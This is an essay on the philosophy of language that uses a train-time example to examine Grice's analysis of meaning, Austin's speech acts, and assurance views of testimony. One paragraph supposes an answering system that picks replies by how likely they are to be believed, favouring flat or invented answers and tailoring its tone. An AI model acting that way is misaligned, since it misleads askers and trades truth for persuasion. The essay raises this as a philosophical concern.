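# Grice's communicative intention, and whether an answer must aim at the hearer's belief

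## Does answering someone mean trying to change what they believe?

Speech act theory, a branch of the philosophy of language, studies what people do in speaking, such as claiming, asking, promising, warning and apologising. Two Oxford philosophers, Paul Grice and J. L. Austin, developed rival accounts of these acts after the Second World War, and the accounts differ over the role of the hearer's belief. Grice explained communication by what a speaker intends to bring about in a hearer. On the account of assertion that later philosophers drew from his work, a speaker who tells you something intends you to believe it partly because you recognise that intention. Austin, in *How To Do Things with Words*, his Harvard lectures of 1955, treated convincing someone as a consequence of speaking, separate from the act of stating or informing.

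Both men had human speakers in mind, but machines now answer questions too, and Grice's view has an odd implication for them. If telling someone something is an attempt to change what they believe, and answering a question is telling, then any answering system (a machine built to answer questions) seems to be trying to change what its askers believe.

### A question about a train

A traveller asks the clerk at the ticket window when the last train to her town leaves, and the clerk answers "23:40". She looks up at the departure board, which also shows 23:40. Then she types the same question to a language model, a program trained on a lot of text to produce text in reply, and gets "23:40" again.

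She learns the same thing each time, if she learns anything, but the sources of the answers differ. The clerk has thoughts about her and may want her to catch her train. The board displays whatever the railway's timetable system sends it. The language model, unlike the board, composes a reply to her particular wording, but philosophers disagree about whether a language model's answers are assertions.

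### Asserting, telling and force

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* defines an assertion as the act of claiming that something is the case. Telling is assertion addressed to a particular hearer. Hinchman's *Assertion and Testimony* points out that English grammar marks the difference, since you assert a proposition but tell a person. A speaker may be able to assert something without telling anyone. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Bill announces that the station is closed, believing that Lisa is still in the room, when she has already left. He has still asserted that the station is closed, but he has arguably failed to tell Lisa anything.

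A speaker can also assert something in front of someone without telling them. If a man in the queue behind the traveller overhears the clerk's "23:40", the clerk has asserted the departure time in front of them both but told only the traveller. Hinchman's earlier paper, *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, relies on this distinction to argue that a speaker becomes responsible for the hearer's belief by addressing the hearer in the way distinctive of telling. If the train actually leaves at 23:10, the traveller has a complaint against the clerk that the man lacks. Richard Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, similarly argues that telling gives the hearer a different kind of reason for belief from ordinary evidence, such as the sight of a train waiting at the platform.

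Philosophers dispute whether telling or assertion is more basic. The natural view is that telling is assertion plus an addressee. Hinchman argues instead that mere assertion is telling without an actual addressee. The dispute matters less for answers, because a question ordinarily comes from someone waiting for the reply, so an answer that is an assertion is normally also a telling.

To understand assertion, we also need to distinguish an utterance's content from its force. The content is the proposition the utterance expresses, and the force is what the speaker does with it. Harris, Fogal and Moss, in *Speech Acts*, give the example "He should be here by now", which a speaker might use to state a fact, to complain or to order someone to go and get him. The German logician Gottlob Frege noticed that content can occur without force. Suppose the clerk says, "If the last train leaves at 23:40,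 you have time for dinner." He expresses the proposition that the last train leaves at 23:40 but doesn't assert it, and his whole sentence could be true if the train left at midnight. His plain "23:40" does have assertoric force, and being a fragment need not prevent this. The philosopher Robert Stainton has argued that people assert things with bare phrases, as when someone watching a car remarks "very fast". The traveller's question supplies the rest of the clerk's proposition.

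### What the clerk does in speaking, and what he does by speaking

Austin distinguished three kinds of act in an utterance, and the clerk's reply contains all of them. The locutionary act is uttering words with a certain sense and reference, as when the clerk uses "23:40" to mean that the last train leaves at that time. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in saying this, such as informing, warning or promising. The perlocutionary act is bringing about an effect by saying it, such as convincing or alarming the hearer. Austin used the remark "It is going to charge" to show that the locutionary and illocutionary acts differ. A hearer may know exactly what the words mean and which animal the speaker is referring to, but still not know whether the speaker is warning him.

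A speaker can perform one act as a means to another. In *Testimony as Speech Act, Testimony as Source*, Graham describes someone who says "dinner is ready" to assert that it is ready, and asserts it to get you to believe it and so bring you to the table. In the same way, the clerk asserts the time so that the traveller will believe it, and perhaps so that she will leave his window.

Austin distinguished illocutionary from perlocutionary acts in two ways. First, a speaker can make an illocutionary act explicit by saying "I warn you that" or "I argue that", but nobody can convince someone by saying "I convince you that". Second, a judge who heard everything the clerk said should be able to decide which illocutionary act the clerk performed, but not whether the traveller believed him. Austin admitted that the distinction is rough, and he denied that the phrases "in saying" and "by saying" are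 a reliable test for it.

On Austin's view, an illocutionary act still needs something from the hearer. A speaker has not warned an audience unless he secures what Austin called uptake, which means that the audience understands both what he said and which act he meant to perform. If the traveller has headphones on and hears nothing, the clerk has at most tried to inform her. The requirement seems right for verbs that take a person as object, such as "tell" or "congratulate". It is less convincing for "assert", as Bill's announcement to the empty room suggests.

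Philosophers who follow Grice, often called intentionalists, drop the requirement of uptake and distinguish three successes. In the simple version that Harris and colleagues set out, the clerk asserts as soon as he speaks with the right intention. He communicates when the traveller recognises what he wants her to believe, and he convinces her when she believes it. She might understand him but not believe him, because she remembers that the railway changed its timetable last week and that this clerk has been on holiday. Nobody in the dispute denies that a hearer can understand an answer without believing it.

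Austin distinguished effects that are the object of a speech act from effects that merely follow from it. Alertness is the object of a warning, but a man who tries to warn someone may succeed only in alarming him. Belief seems to be the object of telling, while the traveller's irritation at the clerk's tone would merely follow from it. The disagreement is over whether trying to produce belief is what makes an act a telling, or whether belief is only what people usually want when they tell each other things.

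### The argument

Put as a sequence, the reasoning that leads from Grice to answering systems is short.

1. To answer a question is to assert or tell.
2. To tell someone something is to intend that they believe it.
3. So whatever answers questions aims at the beliefs of those who ask.

Austin gives only limited support to the claim that answering is telling. He lists "asking or answering a question" among illocutionary acts, but lists "giving some information" separately. His list therefore treats answering as something done in speaking, but doesn't settle whether it is always asserting. The purpose of questions supports the claim better. Most intentionalists, as Harris and colleagues report, class questions with requests and commands, because the person who asks wants the hearer to respond with an answer. The traveller wants to find out about the train, and a reply that asserted nothing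 about it would leave her no better informed. The claim is therefore plausible for plain answers to plain questions. It is less plausible for a reply such as "23:40, at a guess", since guessing appears to be weaker than asserting.

The claim that telling someone something means intending them to believe it is older than Grice. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce held that "every assertion involves an effort to make the intended interpreter believe what is asserted" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Grice later analysed speaker meaning, or what a speaker means by an utterance on a particular occasion, as three connected intentions. Philosophers who applied his analysis to assertion gave Peirce's idea a more exact form. The claim is only that the speaker tries to produce belief, so it is not refuted by the traveller who disbelieves the clerk, or by Austin's observation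 that one can establish whether a man was arguing without asking whether he convinced anybody. An objector needs a case in which someone tells without trying to produce belief, or an account of telling on which the speaker is trying to do something else. John Searle, who built on Austin's work, proposed an account on which the speaker essentially intends to be understood.

The premise also covers liars. A clerk who knows that the last train leaves at 23:10 but answers "23:40" has still told the traveller something, and like an honest clerk, he wants her to believe it.

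The conclusion is about "whatever answers questions", and the two premises imply that anything that answers a question intends the asker to believe the answer. A departure board seems to answer questions, but it intends nothing. One might reply that the board does not strictly answer anyone, and that the railway's staff do the telling through it. One might instead restrict the premises to human speakers, or take "aims" in the conclusion to mean something other than "intends". The first reply is harder to apply to the language model. The railway's staff can plausibly count as the tellers because they drew up the timetable that the board displays, but quite possibly nobody at the company that trained the model has ever considered when this train leaves, so it is harder to find a person behind the model's "23:40".

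The conclusion matters because a reply can be believed without being true. If an answering system chooses replies by how likely each is to produce belief, it may choose a flat "23:40" over "23:40 on weekdays, but check the board", even on a Sunday. It may prefer an invented reference to the official timetable to both. Choosing replies this way favors whatever produces belief, true or not, unless something else in the system's design favors true replies. A crude system would have few ways to influence belief, but a capable one might adjust its tone, its choice of facts and its show of confidence to the person asking.

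### Four things that "aims at belief" can mean

Whether the conclusion holds depends on what "aims" means. In the most familiar sense, an aim is what a speaker intends on a given occasion. The clerk aims at the traveller's belief in this sense if he speaks in order to get her to believe the train leaves at 23:40. This kind of aim is a fact about the speaker's mind, so the board has none, and the model has one only if it has intentions.

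An act can also have a point, or be subject to a norm, regardless of what the person performing it wants. A bored clerk who tells a traveller the time may not care whether she believes him. The point of his act is still, arguably, to let her know the time, and she can fault him if he had no idea and made it up. Accounts of this kind differ on whether the norm involves the hearer. Timothy Williamson's well-known proposal, that one must assert only what one knows, concerns only the speaker. Manuel García-Carpintero's variant requires that the assertion put the audience in a position to know. For Hinchman, the point of telling is to give the hearer reasons to believe, which is different from trying to convince him, and the hearer decides whether to form the belief.

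A practice or device can also have a function, which here means that it persists because of some effect it has had. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, whose view Harris and colleagues summarise, holds that the grammatical form used for statements has the function of inducing belief in the proposition expressed. Earlier utterances of that form produced beliefs, which helps explain why people kept using it. Speakers don't need to intend the effect each time. Millikan's claim is about grammatical forms, and "23:40" on a departure board is not a full sentence, but the reasoning extends easily to boards. Railways keep putting them up partly because passengers believe them and arrive on time.

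Finally, a trained system has an objective, the quantity by which its developers score or select its outputs in training or use. This quantity may or may not depend on what the asker comes to believe. If the developers score a model's answers about trains against the timetable, the traveller's belief does not affect the score. If they score the answers by whether travellers report being convinced, the score depends directly on belief. The score can depend on belief even if the model has no intention about the traveller, just as a plant breeder can select fruit for sweetness without the fruit intending to be sweet.

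An account can avoid the hearer's belief in one of these senses and keep it in another. Millikan's account does not require a speaker's intention, but it still makes producing belief the function of statements. Williamson's norm does not mention the hearer, but someone who accepts it can still think that assertion survives as a practice because it spreads beliefs. Likewise, even if language models have no intentions, their developers may still select them for being believed. And a model scored only on whether its answers match the timetable would still answer the traveller in a language whose statements, if Millikan is right, have the function of producing belief.

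## Grice's analysis of telling as three connected intentions

The claim that telling involves intending belief gets its exact form from Grice's twelve-page article *Meaning* (1957). Grice disliked publishing, and Strawson and Wiggins (2001) report in *Paul Grice* that the article appeared some years after he wrote it, and only after "persistent bullying" by Peter Strawson, a former pupil. In the article, Grice builds his analysis of speaker meaning by proposing a simple condition, finding a case that meets it although nobody in the case means anything, and then adding to the condition.

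### Natural and non-natural meaning

Grice first separates two uses of the verb "mean". We can say that spots on a patient's skin mean measles, or that three rings on the bell of a bus mean that the bus is full. Grice calls the meaning of the spots natural and the meaning of the rings non-natural, and he offers several tests for telling them apart.

The clearest test is whether what is meant has to be true. If the spots mean measles, the patient has measles, and the doctor would contradict herself by adding that he hasn't. The rings can mean that the bus is full even if the conductor is mistaken and half the seats are empty. Another difference is that the conductor meant by the rings that the bus was full, or at least should have meant it, while nobody meant anything by the spots. We can also put the meaning of the rings in quotation marks, as "the bus is full", but not the meaning of the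 spots.

The clerk's "23:40" has non-natural meaning by these tests. It means that the last train leaves at 23:40 even if the railway has moved it to 23:10. The traveller might also see people running towards the platform and conclude that a train is about to leave. If no train is about to leave, the running didn't mean that one was.

Grice preferred the division between natural and non-natural meaning to the older one between natural and conventional signs, because some gestures have non-natural meaning without relying on a convention. He therefore wanted an analysis that covered gestures as well as sentences.

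### Why a tendency to produce belief is not enough

The philosopher C. L. Stevenson had already proposed an account of meaning that did not rely on intentions in *Ethics and Language* (1944). As Grice presents it, a sign means something if it tends to produce an attitude, such as a belief, in an audience and tends to result from that attitude in a speaker. On this account, "23:40" means what it does because people who believe the train leaves then tend to say so, and people who hear them tend to believe it.

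Grice objects that a tail coat would pass this test. People who think they are about to go to a dance tend to put one on, and people who see them do it tend to conclude that they are going to a dance. Yet nobody would say that putting on the coat has non-natural meaning. Stevenson had also required that the tendencies depend on conditioning that accompanies the sign's use in communication. Grice replies that if this requires only that people learn the response, the tail coat still passes, since people learn what tail coats are for. If it requires that people use the sign to communicate, the account assumes what it was supposed to explain.

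The account also counts too much as part of what a speaker means. Telling someone that Jones is an athlete tends to make him believe that Jones is tall, but that isn't part of what the speaker means. Stevenson's answer was that a rule of language permits us to speak of athletes who aren't tall. The only plausible reason Grice finds for this rule is that the phrase "athletes who aren't tall" makes sense, which is again a fact about meaning. The clerk's "23:40" might also lead the traveller to believe that the station stays open late, but he hasn't told her that.

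Grice's last objection to a causal account was that it covers only what a sign means in general and leaves out what a particular speaker means by it on a particular occasion, which may be different. He suspected that a sign's general meaning depends on what people mean by it when they use it, though he admitted that this was controversial.

### From the handkerchief to the drawing

Grice's own first proposal replaces the tendency with an intention. A person means something by an utterance if they intend it to make an audience believe something, and what they mean is what they intend the audience to believe. He uses "utterance" for anything by which a person might mean something, including a gesture or a picture.

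Grice gives the counterexample of someone who leaves B's handkerchief near the scene of a murder so that the detective will believe B is the murderer. This person intends to produce a belief but hasn't told the detective anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Communication* adds that the detective would form a very different belief if he knew who had left the handkerchief. Grice concludes that the speaker must also intend the audience to recognise the intention to produce the belief.

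Three further cases show that this is still not enough. Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist on a dish. He intends her to believe that John is dead, and no doubt intends her to recognise this intention. A child who feels faint lets its mother see how pale it is, hoping she will help. A man leaves the china that his daughter has broken lying around for his wife to see. Grice denies that any of them means anything, in the non-natural sense, by what they do. He thinks that openly letting someone know something, as they do, differs from telling them.

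Grice finds the difference by comparing a photograph with a drawing. A man shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X. The photograph would make Mr X suspicious even if he had found it by accident, and the man knows this. If the man instead draws the scene and shows Mr X the drawing, Mr X will learn nothing about his wife from it unless he thinks the man is informing him rather than doodling or trying to make art. Grice concludes that the man means something by the drawing but nothing by the photograph. Telling therefore requires something that was missing from Herod's case, namely that the audience's recognition of the intention should help to produce the belief.

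A deliberate frown seems to be a problem for this analysis. People take a spontaneous frown as a sign of displeasure, and they reach the same conclusion when they recognise that someone is frowning deliberately to convey displeasure. Recognising the intention therefore seems to make no difference, as with the photograph. Grice replies that we should compare two deliberate frowns, one that the onlooker recognises as meant to convey displeasure and one that the onlooker does not. An onlooker who thinks that the frowner is rehearsing for a play has little reason to believe that she is displeased, so the onlooker's belief does depend on recognising her intention.

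Suppose the clerk says nothing and turns his screen so that the traveller can read the live timetable. She would have believed the timetable even if she had seen it by chance, so by Grice's test the clerk has let her know when the train leaves but hasn't told her. Yet he seems to have answered her question. If so, the first premise of the argument about answering systems, that to answer is to assert or tell, holds for answers in words but not for every helpful response to a question.

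Neale (1992), in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, doubts Grice's judgement about Herod and collects spoken examples that count against requiring the hearer to rely on the speaker's intention. Someone says in a squeaky voice, "I can speak in a squeaky voice." Someone shouts "I'm right here" to a person who is looking for him. The sound of each utterance makes its truth obvious, so the hearer doesn't need to rely on the speaker's intention, yet both speakers surely mean what they say. These examples are more persuasive than Herod's because we have firmer intuitions about plain sentences than about what someone means by presenting a severed head. Neale would drop the requirement and accept that Herod meant that John was dead. That change alone would leave the hearer's belief in the analysis, since the speaker would still intend to produce it.

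### The three clauses

Grice sums up his result in a short formula. A person who means something makes an utterance with the intention of "inducing a belief by means of the recognition of this intention". The intention seems to refer to itself, which looks paradoxical, though Grice denied that it was. As Neale recounts, he later followed a suggestion of Strawson's and set the parts out as separate intentions, none of which has to refer to itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts this version to assertion. With *p* standing for any proposition, a speaker asserts that *p* by an utterance if and only if there is some hearer for whom the speaker intends:

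1. that the utterance produce in the hearer the belief that *p*;
2. that the hearer recognise intention 1;
3. that intention 1 be at least part of the hearer's reason for believing that *p*.

The clerk's answer fits all three clauses in the ordinary case. He says "23:40" to get the traveller to believe that the last train leaves at 23:40. He says it to her, straight after her question, and expects her to see that he is informing her, not reading a number out to a colleague. He also expects her to treat this as a reason to believe him. The sound of "23:40" is not evidence about trains in the way a locomotive standing at the platform is. She believes the clerk partly because someone who ought to know evidently wants her to believe it. If she learned that he had been reading the number to a colleague, she would lose that reason.

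The word "part" in the third clause allows the hearer to have other reasons for believing the speaker. The traveller may also trust the clerk because the departure board shows the same time. But Grice adds that the speaker must see some chance that the hearer's recognition of his intention will contribute to her belief. If the clerk is certain that she will believe the time whether or not she recognises what he intends, he does not have the third intention.

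The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) illustrates the hearer's side with an example that involves no words. You are driving at night, and an oncoming driver flashes her lights. You work out that she must intend you to believe that your own lights are off, that she wouldn't intend this unless they were off, and so that they are off. Grice held that recognizing the intention must work in this way, as a reason for the belief and not merely a cause of it.

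Grice was analysing meaning and did not offer a definition of assertion, and the flashing driver also shows a problem with adapting his analysis into one. The driver satisfies all three clauses, but few people would say that she has asserted anything. Strawson and Wiggins similarly note that Grice's speaker "tells" the audience something only in an extended sense, since the means need not be linguistic. Hints raise the same difficulty. Someone who answers "I have to work" when a friend suggests the cinema intends the friend to believe that he can't come, and to believe it by recognising what he is getting at. He communicates that he can't come but asserts only that he has to work.

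The three clauses therefore seem too broad as a definition of assertion. This doesn't affect the argument about answering systems, which requires only that everyone who tells satisfies clause 1. Clause 1 can also be disputed, and Grice later revised it because of cases such as the exam candidate who gives the date of Waterloo to an examiner who already knows it. Other critics found speakers who satisfy all three clauses while hiding a further intention from the hearer.

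### What the speaker hopes will follow

Speakers usually want more than the hearer's belief. The clerk, for example, may also hope that the traveller will catch her train or leave his window. Grice excludes such hopes from what the clerk means because of the role that recognition plays in his analysis.

The clerk intends the traveller to believe that the last train leaves at 23:40, partly because she recognises that he intends her to believe it. He then expects the belief to make her leave for the platform without further help. Once she believes it, she will hurry whether or not she thinks again about what he intended. Her departure therefore depends on the belief alone, and only the speaker's primary intention, here the intention to produce the belief, determines what he means.

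It follows that a kind clerk, an impatient clerk, and a lying clerk who wants the traveller to miss her train can all tell her exactly the same thing. The liar's plan explains why he says "23:40", but it is not part of what he means. This is also why later philosophers reserve the term "communicative intention" for intentions directly concerned with the communication and treat the speaker's other purposes as ulterior goals.

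A hearer's action can still be part of what a speaker means if the speaker intends recognition of his intention to produce it directly. Grice imagines wanting a very avaricious man to leave his room. If Grice throws a pound note out of the window, the man will run after it whether or not he recognises why Grice threw it, so Grice means nothing by throwing it. If Grice points to the door instead, he intends the man to leave partly because the man sees that Grice wants him to, so he does mean something by pointing. Likewise, if the clerk points the traveller to the exit, he intends her to leave because she recognises that he wants her to. He doesn't intend her recognition to have that effect if he tells her the time in the hope that she will leave.

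For statements, then, Grice counts the hearer's belief as part of the communicative act, but not the effects of that belief.

### Intentions without conscious plans

An analysis that required speakers to rehearse three intentions before speaking would be false of nearly everything people say, including a clerk's naming a time at a ticket window. Grice saw this worry and denied that he was filling our talk with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". He thought that speakers plan what to convey comparatively rarely, and he didn't treat even a plan as conclusive, since a man may announce that he will use a familiar word in an unfamiliar way and then slip back into the familiar use. In the same way, a man may plan to throw a letter in the dustbin and absent-mindedly take it to the post.

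Where there is no plan, Grice allows other evidence of what a speaker intends. We take him to intend what people normally convey by the words, unless we have a good reason not to, such as learning that he never knew the usage. We likewise presume that people intend the normal consequences of their actions. When the words leave doubt, we use the context. If a man at a fire calls for a pump, we don't bring him a bicycle pump. We can also ask the speaker afterwards, though in a few hard cases his answer may be closer to a decision than a memory. Grice's example is a philosopher explaining an unclear passage in his own work.

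On this view, the clerk can answer while thinking about his supper and still intend the traveller to believe him. People who give a time when asked about a train normally intend to inform the person who asked, and nothing in the clerk's behaviour suggests that he is an exception. However, evidence about a particular speaker could defeat this presumption.

Although the clerk's intention decides what he means, he can't mean anything he likes. Neale explains that nobody can intend to produce an effect that they think they have little or no hope of producing. So the clerk can't mean by "23:40" that the waiting room is closed, unless he and the traveller have agreed on a code. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the speaker's intention determines what he means, and the hearer uses the established meaning of his words to work it out.

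Grice concludes that linguistic intentions are very like other intentions, since we judge both by very similar criteria. This inference is hasty, because similar evidence can point to different states of mind. But it does address the worry that speakers don't consciously plan what they mean. A cook who reaches for the salt intends to season the soup without saying so to herself, and a speaker's intentions don't have to be any more explicit.

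Grice was less sure about devices. His general rule was roughly that a thing has non-natural meaning if somebody meant something by it. He was inclined to say that a traffic light's change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, but he found it very unnatural to say that somebody, such as the town corporation, meant this by the change. He thought that the light's meaning still involved "some sort of reference to somebody's intentions", but he didn't explain what sort. The departure board raises the same difficulty, because its "23:40" means that the last train leaves at 23:40, although perhaps nobody at the railway means this by that particular display.

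## Why recognising the speaker's intention should give a reason to believe

Grice's third clause requires the speaker to intend that the hearer's recognition of his intention be part of her reason for believing him. A customer can easily tell that a salesman wants her to believe a car has had one careful owner, but it isn't obvious why recognising his intention should give her a reason to believe it.

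### Reasons and causes

Grice imagines a man with an unusual constitution to argue that recognition must work as a reason. He tells the man that whenever he, Grice, grunts in a special way, he wants the man to blush. From then on, the man blushes whenever he recognises the grunt and, with it, Grice's intention. The man's recognition of the intention brings about the intended effect, but Grice denies that the grunt means anything. The recognition causes the blush but isn't the man's reason for blushing, because he doesn't blush for a reason at all.

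In *Utterer's Meaning and Intentions* (1969), Grice made the same point about amusement. Suppose a man puts on an absurd hat to amuse a friend. He wants the friend to recognise this intention, and he expects him to laugh partly because the attempt is so obvious. If the third clause required only that recognition cause the effect, the man would have meant something by putting on the hat. Grice's wording excludes such cases because, he thought, nobody has reasons for being amused. That may be too strong, since we do ask people what they find funny, but the man's wish to amuse his friend is hardly the friend's reason for being amused.

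Grice concluded from the grunt example that the intended effect must be, in some sense, within the hearer's control. This is awkward for belief, because the traveller at the ticket window can't simply decide to believe that her train leaves at noon. Grice replied that we do speak of refusing to believe something, and that having a reason to believe is at least quite like having a motive for accepting. He may not need anything as strong as control, because beliefs, unlike blushes, respond to reasons. The man in the grunt example will blush even if he decides that a grunt is a poor reason to. But if the traveller decides that the clerk's word is a poor reason for believing that the train leaves at 23:40, and she has no other, she will normally stop believing it.

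The third clause therefore excludes some ways of producing belief that the first two allow. Suppose the clerk has hypnotised the traveller so that she believes whatever she recognises he wants her to believe. He says "23:40", relying on the hypnosis. He intends her recognition to cause her belief, as in Grice's example of the blushing man, but not to give her a reason for it, so in Grice's sense he hasn't told her anything.

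### The employee's smile

A speaker can intend to give the hearer a reason and still conceal part of what he is doing. In the 1969 article, Grice describes an employee playing bridge against his boss. The employee wants the boss to win, and he wants the boss to know this, but he thinks it would be crude to announce that he has a good hand or to signal it. So when he gets a good hand, he smiles in a way that is very like a spontaneous smile of pleasure, but not quite like one. He hopes that the boss will notice the difference and reason as follows:

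1. That wasn't a real smile. He was imitating one.
2. He isn't bluffing, because this is bridge and he wouldn't try to beat his boss by a trick like that.
3. So he probably has a good hand, and he was hoping that I would take the smile as genuine and find out.
4. So I won't raise my partner's bid.

The employee satisfies all three clauses. He intends the boss to believe that he has a good hand and to recognise this intention. He also intends the recognition to be part of the boss's reason for the belief, since a smile that the boss knows to be fake is not in itself a sign of good cards. Yet Grice denies that the employee means by his smile that he has a good hand. The boss thinks he has seen through the employee, but he has done what the employee planned. The employee wants the boss to recognise his intention without realising that the employee wants it recognised.

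Peter Strawson had already described a similar case in *Intention and Convention in Speech Acts* (1964). A man arranges fake evidence for a claim in view of someone else. He knows he is being watched, and he knows that the watcher doesn't realise he knows. The watcher can tell that the evidence is fake, but he concludes that the man wants him to believe the claim. He trusts the man not to want this unless the claim is true, so he believes it. Strawson added a fourth clause, which requires the speaker to intend the hearer to recognise his intention that she recognise what he wants her to believe. The employee doesn't satisfy this clause, because his plan depends on the boss not recognising that intention.

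Grice discusses a more elaborate case from Stephen Schiffer, in which a man who wants a guest to leave sings "Tipperary" in a raucous voice. He lets the guest see both that he wants him gone and that he wants him to know it. But he hopes the guest will think, "He wants me to believe that he is driving me out with the noise. Really, he is hoping that I will go because I can see he wants me to." The guest then leaves for that reason. The host satisfies Strawson's clause, since he is open about wanting the guest to recognise his wish. But he conceals that he wants the guest to figure out how the hint works. A fifth clause would require him to be open about this too.

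Five clauses may not be enough. Each new clause introduces another intention, which a devious enough speaker could also try to hide. If every such case requires another clause, we never finish the analysis, and an ordinary speaker would need an endless series of intentions to announce that dinner is ready. Grice considered whether the series might stop by itself, since nobody can intend a result he sees no chance of achieving, and few hearers could follow a sixth or seventh layer of this reasoning. But it would be odd for the number of clauses in a definition of meaning to depend on how clever the people were.

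Grice's alternative was a single prohibition. The speaker must not intend the hearer to rely on some step in her reasoning while also intending her to think that he doesn't want her to rely on it. The employee violates this because he wants the boss to rely on the thought that he faked the smile, but also to think that he hoped it would pass as genuine. The singing host violates it too, because he wants his guest to leave out of respect for his wishes, but to think that the noise was supposed to be the reason for leaving. The station clerk obeys the prohibition, since he expects the traveller to rely on the thought that he wants her to believe that the train leaves at 23:40, and he doesn't want to mislead her about that. The prohibition also demands less of speakers than a list of intentions would, because the clerk can obey it just by not being devious.

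Other philosophers tried to avoid the regress by taking Grice's original formula literally. Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* cites Gilbert Harman, Simon Blackburn and François Recanati for this approach. On this approach, the speaker has one intention, that the hearer respond by recognising this very intention. A hearer who recognises it recognises all of it, so no part of it remains hidden.

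Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson objected in *Relevance* (1986) that an intention that refers to itself is too much for a human mind. They argued that to fully grasp a thought that refers to another thought, we must be able to replace the reference with the other thought's content. For example, you don't fully grasp Ann's intention to carry out Bob's plan until you know what the plan is. When an intention refers to itself, the content we put in contains the same reference again, so the replacement never ends. The objection isn't conclusive, because members of a club can know a rule that requires them to know all the club's rules, including that one. But Grice's prohibition avoids the dispute, since it requires no intention that refers to itself.

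### The speaker's intention as evidence

Even if the clerk hides none of his communicative intentions, we need to know why the traveller should treat his wanting her to believe something as a reason to believe it. Grice's own examples make this puzzling. The detective would lose his reason for suspecting B if he learned that the handkerchief was left there to incriminate B, yet the traveller is supposed to gain a reason to believe something by seeing that the clerk wants her to believe it.

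One answer is that the clerk's intention is evidence. The traveller can reason as follows:

1. The clerk wants me to believe that the last train leaves at 23:40.
2. He has no motive for deceiving me, so he probably believes it himself.
3. He works here and has the timetable, so his beliefs about trains are probably true.
4. So the last train probably leaves at 23:40.

On this reading, recognising the intention is only the first step towards belief. The traveller also needs grounds for thinking that the clerk is sincere and well informed, and Grice's analysis doesn't supply them. This explains why the salesman is less convincing than the clerk. His customer can see just as clearly what he wants her to believe, but he has an obvious motive for saying it whether or not it is true. It also explains the detective's reaction, since people who plant evidence at a murder scene are usually trying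 to deceive someone.

Richard Moran thinks that this reading misdescribes what happens when we believe a speaker. Graham sets out two of his arguments in a review of Moran's book *The Exchange of Words* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The first is that if speech mattered only as an indication of what people believe, we should prefer indications that they can't fake, and ideally we would read their minds. The second starts from Moran's observation that a footprint or a cigarette butt comes to seem "fraudulent, or tainted evidence" when we learn that someone left it to make us believe something. Speakers always produce their tellings deliberately, so if tellings were evidence, we should distrust them all.

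Graham replies that asking people is often the only way to find out what they believe. Watching Moran read could show us that he likes Proust, but not what he thinks about telling. Graham also denies that evidence is always suspect when someone produces it deliberately. We imagine that someone left the footprint to frame an innocent man, but people can also produce evidence for our benefit. A theist might think that God arranged the evidence for the laws of nature so that we could read his thoughts, without concluding that God is deceiving us.

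Graham seems right about deliberate evidence. A footprint is ordinarily evidence of where someone walked because people leave footprints without trying to, so it stops being good evidence when we learn that somebody planted it. The traveller never thought that the clerk had said "23:40" by accident, so learning that he said it on purpose gives her no less reason to believe it.

Moran's point about mind-reading is harder to dismiss. Nickel, in *Assurance views of testimony*, adapts an example in which Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are still edible and Serena believes they are. A device that detected Serena's belief might not settle the question for Henrik, because he may have had food poisoning recently and want stronger evidence than she does. But if she assures him that the food is fine, she can take his standards into account. Similarly, the clerk's private belief about the train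 might be good enough for his own purposes, but when he tells the traveller, she can reasonably expect him to have considered that she has no other way home.

### Giving one's word

Moran's alternative is a version of the assurance view. As he acknowledges in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, he is developing an idea from the philosopher Angus Ross, who argued in 1986 that speakers don't offer their words as evidence. A speaker chooses what to say, so he can't honestly present his choice of words as a sign that they are true, but he can guarantee their truth. Moran uses this idea to explain why recognition matters in Grice's analysis. The speaker makes his utterance a reason for the hearer to believe his statement by openly taking responsibility for its truth, and she recognises that he is doing so.

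Hinchman describes the same act as an invitation to trust. Suppose a woman sees that you need to know the time and tells you that it is noon, but you don't treat her word as any reason to believe it. Hinchman thinks she may feel slighted, which she wouldn't if you had overheard her telling someone else. She would also have no cause to feel slighted if you had seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because you would be doubting the watch, not her. Hinchman infers that by telling you the time she offered you something other than evidence, and that you refused it.

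Speakers sometimes deliberately avoid inviting the hearer's trust. In Hinchman's example, Stephen wants Anna to realise that she was cruel to her mother, but he knows they will quarrel if he tells her so. Instead he remarks, as if thinking aloud, that some of the things said at her parents' house seemed a bit cruel. Anna can treat his apparent opinion as evidence, but she can't demand that he justify it, as she could if he had told her. Hinchman uses this distinction between telling and providing evidence to deal with Strawson's case of the fake evidence. The man in that case tries to influence the watcher only by producing evidence and doesn't invite his trust, so an account of telling can exclude the case without a further clause about openness.

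Hinchman's definition of telling assumes that its point is to give reasons, not to convince. A sincere speaker tells you something if you recognise that he intends this very recognition to give you access to an entitlement to believe it. You acquire the entitlement by trusting him. He will usually want you to form the belief as well, but Hinchman counts that as a further effect. For example, you might trust a friend who looks at what she thinks is a window and tells you that it is sunny, but still not believe her because you know the window is a lifelike painting.

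Even if the clerk offers the traveller a reason in this way, it may not be a good one. Nickel points out that a guarantee doesn't by itself improve the hearer's position, because the speaker could be lying, careless or incompetent. Henrik needs some reason to trust Serena before he eats the leftovers. But if he has one, that reason seems to be what justifies believing her, and her assurance seems to add little.

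Defenders of the assurance view can point out that a hearer who is challenged can refer the challenge back to the speaker. If a friend doubts that the train leaves at 23:40, the traveller can reply that the clerk told her so and leave the clerk to justify the claim. Nickel calls this passing the buck. Speakers who know that hearers can do this have a motive to say only what they can defend, which makes them more reliable.

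This defence brings the assurance view close to the evidence reading. As Graham reconstructs Moran's position in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the hearer assumes that the speaker wouldn't have given her a right to complain unless he had good grounds for his claim, and concludes that he probably does. She thus infers the likely truth of what he says from his behaviour. Graham compares this to a speed limit. Only the police can enforce the limit, but their power to do so gives every driver a reason to expect that most others won't go much faster. Similarly, the man in the queue who overhears the clerk can draw the same conclusion as the traveller, although only she has a right to complain. On Graham's interpretation, Moran accepts this.

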